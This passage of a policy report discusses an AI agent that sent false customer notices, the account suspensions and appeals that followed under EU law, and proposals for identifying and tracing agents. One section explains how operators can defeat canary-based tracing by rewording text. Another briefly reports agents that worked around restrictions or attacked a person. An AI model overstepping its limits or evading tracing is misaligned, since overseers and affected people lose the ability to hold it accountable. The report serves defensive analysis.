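We can crudely compare the two orders by adding up how long customers believe the false notice. When she acts first, 70 people wait an average of 2 hours 25 minutes for the correction, about 170 hours in all. When Google acts first, 20 people wait until 5 p.m. at the latest and another 20 wait three days, roughly 1,600 hours in all. The suspension nearly halves the number of people misled, but together they believe the notice for about nine times as many hours.

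That result depends on how soon she notices. If she had stopped the agent after a little under six hours, and sent the corrections just as promptly afterwards, the harm would have equalled that from Google's suspension. If Google had restored the account after one day instead of three, the two would have been equal at about three hours. An agent that ran from midnight until she got up at seven would exceed both limits, so she should want Google to step in at night.

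Google could have achieved most of both benefits by blocking outgoing mail and leaving the mailbox readable. It already does something similar for advertisers, who can still open any page of a suspended Google Ads account, download reports, change security settings and appeal, but can do almost nothing else (Google, 2024). Read-only access suits a mailbox that Google suspects of sending spam. It would be riskier if Google suspected a hijacking, because the thief could keep searching the mail for bank details.

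### When the notice doesn't identify the problem

In the incident above, the shopkeeper knows about the false notices because a customer phoned. Without that call, she would have only Google's message about a possible bot, which would have at least three possible explanations. The agent might have misbehaved, a thief might have got into the account, or Google's filter might have made a mistake.

| What she assumes | What she would probably do | What happens if she is wrong |
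|---|---|---|
| The agent misbehaved | Stop it and read its log | She loses its help for a while, and a thief may still have her password |
| A thief got in | Change her passwords and wipe the spare computer | She destroys the agent's log, perhaps the only record she can still reach |
| The filter made a mistake | Appeal, open another mailbox and let the agent carry on | The agent repeats the harm from a new address |

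Her safest first step is to stop the agent and copy its log to another device, which does little harm under any of the three explanations. She then needs the sign-in history to tell a thief from an agent, but the suspension has probably blocked her access to it.

People who weren't using agents have also had to guess in this way. Jasmine Ault, who lives in Toronto, lost her Facebook and Instagram accounts in September 2026. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), citing The Canadian Press and CBC News, says Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Ault suspects an attempted hack, because she found a record of suspicious logins and Meta's records linked her phone number to someone in India. Meta hasn't said publicly whether she is right. Owners who hear only about forbidden content have little reason to look for a break-in. Athenia Rodney, who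 runs a group called JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, although Constantin reports that hackers had seized them.

Providers have a good reason to be vague, since a precise explanation after each suspension would save a persistent spammer a lot of experimenting. But much of what an operator needs to know would not help an abuser. Google could tell the shopkeeper that it acted because of mail sent through a particular app between 9:00 and 9:40, since a spammer already knows what they sent and when. Revealing that 40 messages were enough to trigger the filter, or that their similar wording set it off, would be more dangerous.

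Providers can also reply that they usually keep the data while an account is locked, as Google said in November. An operator who only wants to find out why the agent went wrong can therefore often wait, and may even benefit from the frozen mailbox, but waiting doesn't help customers who think their vouchers expire on Friday.

### How well appeals work

An operator who doesn't know why an account was suspended also has trouble writing an appeal. For some violations, Google reviews at most two appeals and closes any later ones. If the shopkeeper uses her first appeal to argue that nobody broke into her account, when Google was objecting to her agent's mail, she has only one left.

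Complaints about failed appeals have also reached the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The Board's June decision, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), was its first on the permanent removal of a whole account. The case, which did not involve AI agents, concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with Meta that these were threats of violence serious enough to justify the ban.

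But the case attracted more than 750 public comments, mostly from people who had lost accounts. Many had never received an explanation, couldn't appeal or couldn't download their content. Some complained that Meta had disabled their accounts after strangers took them over. Others had their appeals refused within moments. Most people who comment on a case like this have a grievance, and the Board calls their experiences anecdotal, but the comments still show where an operator is likely to get stuck.

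The Oversight Board also criticised Meta for having almost no penalties on Instagram between mild ones and a ban. Meta had restricted this user's account ten times, but the restrictions only stopped him from broadcasting live. The Board suggested making an account read-only for a set period. It wanted a penalty that would better influence the user's behaviour, but a read-only account would also let an agent's operator keep access to the evidence.

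In its principles for the industry, the Board wants companies to tell users which rule they broke and what part automation played. Users should still be able to see the reasons after losing the account, and to explain in writing why the decision was wrong. It adds that running an appeal through the same automated process again is not an effective review. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations to Meta. In July, Board member Michael McConnell still described appeal mechanisms as "opaque, impractical or unavailable", quoted in Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026).

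Constantin reports that a Meta spokesman defended the company's automation, saying its newer tools make 13% fewer errors than human moderators and find 10% more rule-breaking. That may be true of ordinary posts, but it doesn't show how well the tools handle cases where an owner's agent or an intruder caused the trouble. Ault bought a Meta Verified subscription for US$14.99, hoping to reach human support, but got another chatbot, which closed her ticket.

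Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of the roughly 8,300 appeals that EU users made in the second half of 2025, according to its *Appeals by Reporters*. The figure includes appeals over both removed posts and suspended accounts. It also can't be read as an error rate, because people who think they were wrongly punished are more likely to appeal.

### What EU law requires

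The Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law, sets rules for notices and appeals, but it gives the fewest rights to email users. Under Article 17, companies that store information for their users must give "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when they suspend an account because the user's information is illegal or breaks their terms. The statement must cover the facts, the rule, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, companies must provide it no later than the day the restriction starts.

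The Act doesn't require companies to give reasons for acting against "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. So the EU's lawmakers partly accepted the argument that companies shouldn't explain themselves to abusers. A company that takes the shopkeeper's agent for a spammer may think it owes her no reasons, although her voucher notices were mistaken rather than intended to deceive.

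Online platforms, which also spread users' information to the public, have two further duties. Article 20 requires them to offer a free complaint system for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcomes, so software can't decide a complaint alone. If software alone decided Hanson's complaint, as Constantin's account suggests, Meta seems to have broken this rule, which applies because she works from Portugal. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days, but it can't bind the platform.

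| Service the shop uses | Statement of reasons | Complaint system | Outside dispute body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social page | Yes | Yes, unless the platform is a small company | Yes, unless the platform is a small company |
| Files in Google Drive | Yes | Generally no | Generally no |
| Gmail | Unclear | No | No |

The Act's preamble excludes email from the definition of an online platform because the sender chooses a limited number of recipients. Both the preamble and *Who does the DSA apply to?*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, treat cloud storage as hosting. Webmail is harder to classify because a mailbox holding years of messages looks like hosting, but the preamble lists interpersonal communication among the services that merely transmit information. Those services don't have to give users a statement of reasons.

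It is also unclear whether Article 17 covers suspected hijacking. A company that locks an account because of an unfamiliar sign-in isn't obviously judging any information the user provided. But the duty applies "regardless of why or how" the company imposed the restriction, so a court could read it broadly. Article 14 requires even an email provider to enforce its terms in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner". The shopkeeper could argue that the suspension breached this requirement, but Article 14 provides no procedure for challenging it.

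An account-wide suspension affects services across these categories, but the preamble applies each rule only to the services within its scope. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* accordingly limits outside disputes to Google services that count as online platforms. YouTube is one of them, so an independent body might review the shopkeeper's loss of a video channel she never uses, but not the loss of her mailbox. ADR Center, a dispute body certified in Italy, takes a wider view, and its *Google Search* invites complaints about whole Google Accounts suspended without explanation. Google says it isn't bound by any such body's decisions, and X says the same of itself in its *Digital Services Act*.

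The results so far are poor for people with suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, started accepting disputes over suspensions in mid-2025. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests, over 5,000 of them within its scope. Platforms gave it the content it needed in fewer than 150 of the cases within its scope, or under 3%, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It overturned 35% of the suspensions it could examine.

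Those 150 cases may not be typical, because they are the ones where the platform chose to cooperate. In most of the rest, the Centre ruled for the user by default, without reviewing the suspension. Platforms don't have to follow these rulings. The Centre's decisions took an average of 65 days across all kinds of dispute.

The procedure also suits agents badly. Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post that broke the rules, but a platform that suspends an agent for posting all night in a regular rhythm may have no single post to send. The Centre does not handle cases about hacked accounts.

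### Asking for the data instead

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to email as much as to social media, can help the shopkeeper get her records even if she can't get her account back. Article 15 gives her the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, which should include records of sign-ins to her account. Under Article 20, she can ask for the data she provided in a format another program can read.

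Google would normally have a month to answer, and could take two more if the request was complex. It could ask for further proof of identity if it had reasonable doubts about who she was, as it likely would if it suspected the account had been hijacked. It could also withhold material to protect other people's rights, and a shop's mailbox contains many other people's names and addresses.

A month is too long to wait before warning customers, and too long to meet one of the GDPR's own deadlines. If the shop were in the EU and its agent had sent one customer's details to another, the shopkeeper might have to report a data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of finding out. She could report what she knew and add details later, but with the mailbox closed, she would be relying on the agent's log to work out which customer's details went to whom.

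Article 22 also limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The person can often demand that a human review the decision. Losing a mailbox that a business depends on might well be serious enough, though a company could argue that a lock the owner can lift by proving her identity is not.

### The move to spare accounts

Operators who fear losing their main account have a reason to run agents elsewhere. After Noah's suspension in November, many developers said they would keep Gemini off their main accounts, and some talked of using burner accounts. Sharma quotes a post by Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, complaining that Google can ban an account with "No warning. No due process".

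A spare account can still be traceable. Google allows people to have several accounts, and if the shopkeeper registers the agent's mailbox in her own name, with her own phone number, Google can still reach her when something goes wrong.

But these honest details also let a company connect the accounts, and X may treat a second one as evasion. Some people who wrote to the Oversight Board had opened new accounts after a ban, and Meta disabled those too. An operator who expects penalties to spread this way has a motive to use a different phone number and an invented name. Anyone the agent harms will then find it harder to reach a person who can switch it off. Scott Shambaugh had this difficulty when an agent with an anonymous operator attacked him.

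There is little evidence that operators are doing this. The developers who talked about burner accounts in November were saying what they intended to do, during one viral weekend. They wanted to protect their mail while trying out a coding tool, not to hide who they were. Shambaugh's attacker did use separate accounts, but there is no sign that the operator chose them out of fear of suspension. Account providers could check whether people open more accounts with new phone numbers after a well-publicised wave of bans.

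## How could a platform tell a permitted agent from an abusive one?

An account provider can often tell that software is running an account, but it also needs to know who is responsible for the software and whether the account's owner agreed to its use. Several existing arrangements and proposals would supply part of this information. Some identify the agent's software, others certify a person, and one identifies the operator only after the agent has caused trouble.

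### What accounts and permissions already show

GitHub's machine accounts and X's labelled accounts link an agent to a person who has agreed to take responsibility for it. How well this works depends on the details the platform collects about that person. GitHub asks for a valid email address, but the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh remained anonymous to everyone outside the company.

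Mailboxes meant for software, such as those from AgentMail and SpaceXAI, suggest to the recipient that an agent is writing. But they don't identify the operator, and a website owner who doesn't want agents can block all of a provider's addresses with one rule.

OAuth provides better evidence about consent, since a token shows that someone signed in to the shopkeeper's account and approved this app for these actions. But the token also works for anyone who steals it. In September, the US standards agency NIST finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers (NIST, 2026).

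### Signed web requests

Websites commonly recognise a bot by its internet address or by the name it gives in each request. Anyone can copy the name, and an address rented from a cloud company may carry a bad reputation from an earlier customer. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes a cryptographic signature instead. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and they wrote the draft for the Web Bot Auth group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

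Suppose the shopkeeper hires a hosted agent from a fictional company, Kiln Assist, and asks it to check clay prices on a supplier's website.

1. Kiln Assist creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a standard place on its own website.
2. The agent prepares a request for the price list. With the private key, it computes a signature covering the supplier's domain name, the web address that leads to the key file, and the times when the signature was made and will expire. The draft recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours.
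3. The agent sends the request with the signature and the address attached.
4. The supplier's site fetches the key file, unless it already has a recent copy, and uses the public key to check the signature.
5. If the check succeeds, the site applies whatever policy it has for Kiln Assist. It might allow ten pages a minute, or it might block the agent.

If the site can't fetch the key file, Meunier and Major advise it to treat the request as unverified and not as a forgery.

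A valid signature proves that the request was signed by someone holding a private key that matches one of Kiln Assist's published keys. It doesn't show whether the agent is harmless or whether the shopkeeper authorised it. A thief with her password could hire the same agent, and its requests to her accounts would carry valid signatures too. A platform would also need something like an OAuth token to find out whether the account holder had agreed.

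The draft also has security gaps. A signature that covers only the supplier's domain name can be copied and reused for any page on that site until it expires, although the agent can limit it to one page. Patton (2025), a Cloudflare engineer, wrote that he and a colleague feared the method might not be secure enough, and proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. If someone steals a key, Kiln Assist can remove it from the file, but sites will accept it until their saved copies of the file expire, which takes up to a day in the draft's example.

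The draft lists working software from Cloudflare, the security company HUMAN and several independent programmers. It covers only web requests, so it would help a social network more than it would help someone who receives an agent's email.

### Agent identifiers with a contact address

A signature leads a site to a web address, but not necessarily to anyone who can stop the agent. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Amazon, propose adding a "card". This is a small file in which the agent's maker or operator can give the agent's name, purpose, expected request rate and contact addresses. Anyone could publish a registry, a list of links to cards.

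Nearly everything on the card is optional, including the contact. The draft warns that people may list details that aren't theirs, so a site should check any signature on the card. Even a valid signature shows only who made the statements.

One field also fits agents poorly because it offers only two values, "fetcher" for requests that a user initiates and "crawler" for autonomous scanning. Neither describes the shop's OpenClaw agent well, since it runs on a schedule and answers whatever it finds.

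### Certifying the person

A personhood credential certifies a human instead of the agent. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, then stores a credential on their phone. When a website requests proof, the phone sends a cryptographic proof that its owner has a valid credential, without revealing which one. The site can also receive a code unique to that person on that site, which lets it detect if they try to open a second account. World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, issues these credentials to people who let it scan their irises.

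X's liveness check is cruder, since it doesn't show that a person has only one account. Neither the check nor a credential shows who operates the account afterwards.

Personhood credentials are still useful against bulk abuse. A spammer who wanted 10,000 accounts would need 10,000 people to enrol, or would have to buy their credentials. A platform could also allow each person one agent account. But the credential hides the person's identity, so it wouldn't help anyone contact the operator of an agent that was causing harm.

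### Tracing an agent through its model provider

Operators who won't identify themselves usually still have an account with a model provider. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, use that account to trace an agent from the outside. They cite a 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its tests. The attack's source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

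In this method, an investigator, such as a platform's abuse team or the police, puts a distinctive reference code, called a canary, in something the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, and the model's provider logs it under the operator's account. The investigator then gives providers the code and the approximate time. A provider that finds the code in its logs can warn or suspend its customer, or disclose the customer's identity if the law requires it.

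GitHub could have tried this on Shambaugh's attacker by posting a code in the discussion where the agent was active. The operator switched between models from several companies, so GitHub might have had to ask each company, but one match would have been enough.

An operator who expects this can have another program reword everything before the model sees it, which destroys the code. So the researchers also tested canaries based on meaning, such as a caller's mood combined with a particular topic and style of speech. They planted five of these in each session and counted a match when the provider's software detected at least three in a conversation, or at least four on web pages and in hacking exercises.

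| Material | Found with no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In the targeted rewriting, the operator knew the full list of possible signals and replaced any that appeared. This defeated most searches of conversations, although planting nine signals instead of five raised the searches' success rate to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the operator's own input, and a scammer's agent is less useful if it loses track of names and sums of money.

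Even a low error rate can produce many false matches. If a provider had 10,000 conversations running at the time, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. With nine signals planted and six required for a match, there would be about 20 wrong matches, but the search would miss the right conversation about a fifth of the time. Chocron and colleagues intend the results as a list for people to review, and a provider that suspended everyone on it would punish many innocent customers. Plain codes are much safer. When nobody tried to remove them, the software recovered every code planted in a conversation or a hacking exercise.

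The method fails if the agent never reads the planted text, if ordinary processing removes the code (a voice agent may mishear it), or if the operator runs the model on their own hardware. It also requires providers to keep logs and cooperate. The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and practice hacking challenges, not a provider's live logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find.

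### The case for proportionate restrictions

Better identification doesn't oblige a platform to let an agent in, but Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms should give it some weight. They start from the premise that a person entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. They write that a subscription service can reasonably stop a customer from lending their login to a friend, because the friend might otherwise have paid. An AI agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer, so it is more like the user's choice of browser.

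That comparison leaves out the agent's maker, which may gain a great deal. Perplexity's Assistant sent screenshots of Amazon's pages to Perplexity's servers. Pattison and colleagues partly address this by requiring the agent to act only for its user, which would forbid collecting training data on the side, but a platform would find it hard to check whether an agent followed that rule.

In return for access, agents would have to identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms would have to disclose what they block and why. A restriction would have to serve its stated aim, be the mildest one that works, and do more good than harm. A platform could restrict agents to prevent fraud, limit server load or protect other people's privacy, but not to shield its own agent from competition. X's ban on scripting its website might pass this test if the official API offered small operators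 the same functions at a reasonable price.

The paper also answers several objections:

- **Agents cost platforms money.** Some platforms told the researchers that an agent answering one question can generate 20 times the traffic of a human user. The researchers would allow limits based on real costs, but doubt that protecting advertising income is a good enough reason, since users may already block adverts.
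- **Data scrapers would pose as personal agents.** At their peak in 2025, scrapers collecting training data produced as much as 32 times the traffic of agents acting for users, according to Cloudflare data that the paper cites. The researchers would let platforms block any that fail to identify themselves properly.
- **Platforms own their servers.** American competition law generally doesn't make a company help its rivals. The researchers want new legislation, and point out that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers.
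- **Agents could overwhelm places built for people.** The researchers accept restrictions there and consider Wikipedia's block of the agent Tom compatible with their principles.

They are less convincing on the danger of autonomous agents. They reply that they are defending only authenticated agents that stay within their instructions, but Anthropic's incidents in 2026 involved agents that its own staff had started and that still worked around restrictions. Even after verifying an agent's identity, a platform cannot be sure how it will behave.

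The researchers suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat secret blocking as deceptive when a platform leads customers to expect full access. They describe the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner released as a discussion draft in June 2026, as very close to their own work.

### What NIST has done so far

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists its aims as supporting industry-led standards, encouraging open-source protocols, and funding or conducting research into agents' security and identity. NIST asked for public comments, with deadlines in March and April, and planned meetings about what was holding back adoption in particular industries.

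NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the most relevant document, asks what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke the agent's keys. These questions are about agents inside businesses, where an administrator controls both the agent and many of the systems it uses, whereas the shopkeeper doesn't control Gmail or the social network.

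The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference notice *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has published a summary of them and plans a project to demonstrate how the technology could work. The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's new term for AI.) In late October NIST added *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on the subject. An account provider therefore can't yet point to a finished NIST standard for recognising a customer's agent.

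### Who would identify themselves, and at what cost?

Abusers have little reason to register honestly. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon one web address and start again with another, and say their protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

Registration could still reduce mistakes. On the hypothetical platform with a million accounts described earlier, the filter flagged 9,500 abusive accounts and 6,000 run by permitted agents. Suppose half of those permitted agents registered, no abusers did, and the platform stopped flagging registered agents. The number of wrongly flagged agents would fall from 6,000 to 3,000.

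The change would be bad for agents that didn't identify themselves. Among flagged accounts run by agents, the permitted share would fall from 39% to 24%, so the platform would have more reason to assume that an unsigned agent was abusive. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is not evidence about the sender. That is sensible while most requests are unsigned, but becomes harder to defend as more honest agents sign.

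Honest operators may also be blocked for identifying themselves, as Manus probably was when Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free controls. Signatures make such blocking more precise. Operators will have a good reason to sign only if platforms offer something in return, such as higher limits or a warning before suspension. Pattison and colleagues would make disclosure compulsory on both sides, but the technical drafts leave each site free to block whomever it likes.

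Web Bot Auth doesn't require a central authority, since anyone with a domain can publish a key, but sites will probably trust names they know. Kiln Assist might have a record of millions of requests, while a new key on the pottery shop's domain would have none. Many sites may let a company such as Cloudflare decide which agents to trust, and its choices would affect agents across much of the web. Employees of Cloudflare, Google and Amazon wrote the drafts, and these companies have commercial interests in which agents get through, though that doesn't make the design unfair. Issuers of personhood credentials would hold similar power over people.

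Small operators would also give up the most privacy. The signing draft recommends keys that represent a company or a role, because a key tied to one person could be used to track them. A hosted agent's customers can share the maker's key. But OpenClaw runs on the shopkeeper's computer, and if its developers shipped the same private key with every copy, anyone could extract it. She would need her own key, and every site her agent visited could then connect its visits to the shop. This may be acceptable for a business, but less so for someone whose agent reads about an illness. The privacy section of the card proposal is still mostly unwritten.

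On sites that people can visit anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let an agent show that somebody had authorised it without naming that person. Tracing with canaries also avoids identifying most operators unless there is an incident. Because it gives investigators a way to identify people, Chocron and colleagues would accept tracing requests only from authorised parties and record each one.

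### Which proposals would lead to a warning?

| Approach | Whom a platform could contact | Would the operator get a warning before suspension? |
|---|---|---|
| Linked agent account | The person who registered it | Only if the platform chooses to send one |
| OAuth permission | The account holder and the app's developer | Only if the platform chooses to send one |
| Signed request | Nobody directly, though the domain may lead to the agent's maker | No |
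| Agent card | The address on the card, if there is one | Possibly, but the draft doesn't require it |
| Personhood credential | Nobody | No |
| Tracing with canaries | The model provider, which knows its customer | Possibly from the model provider, but usually after some harm |
| Proportionate restriction | The person the agent names, unless it may stay anonymous | Probably, where a warning would be enough to stop the harm |

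The agent card comes closest to providing a proper incident contact, because it is available to any site the agent visits, even those where the operator has no account. For a hosted agent, the address would normally reach the maker, such as Kiln Assist, which would then have to work out which customer's agent had caused the trouble and either pass the message on or stop the agent.

None of the technical proposals requires a platform to use the contact. The principle of proportionate restriction would require it, at least when a warning could solve the problem in time. An agent sending one false notice a minute is a harder case. The platform could revoke the agent's token and write to the operator at the same time.

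An agent's operator also needs to inform the people the agent has affected. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists coordinating with affected parties as one of ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they say it may also apply to those that deploy them.

The shopkeeper should give the platform a contact address on a service her agent doesn't use, and not give the agent access to that account, so that she is sure to see any warning herself.
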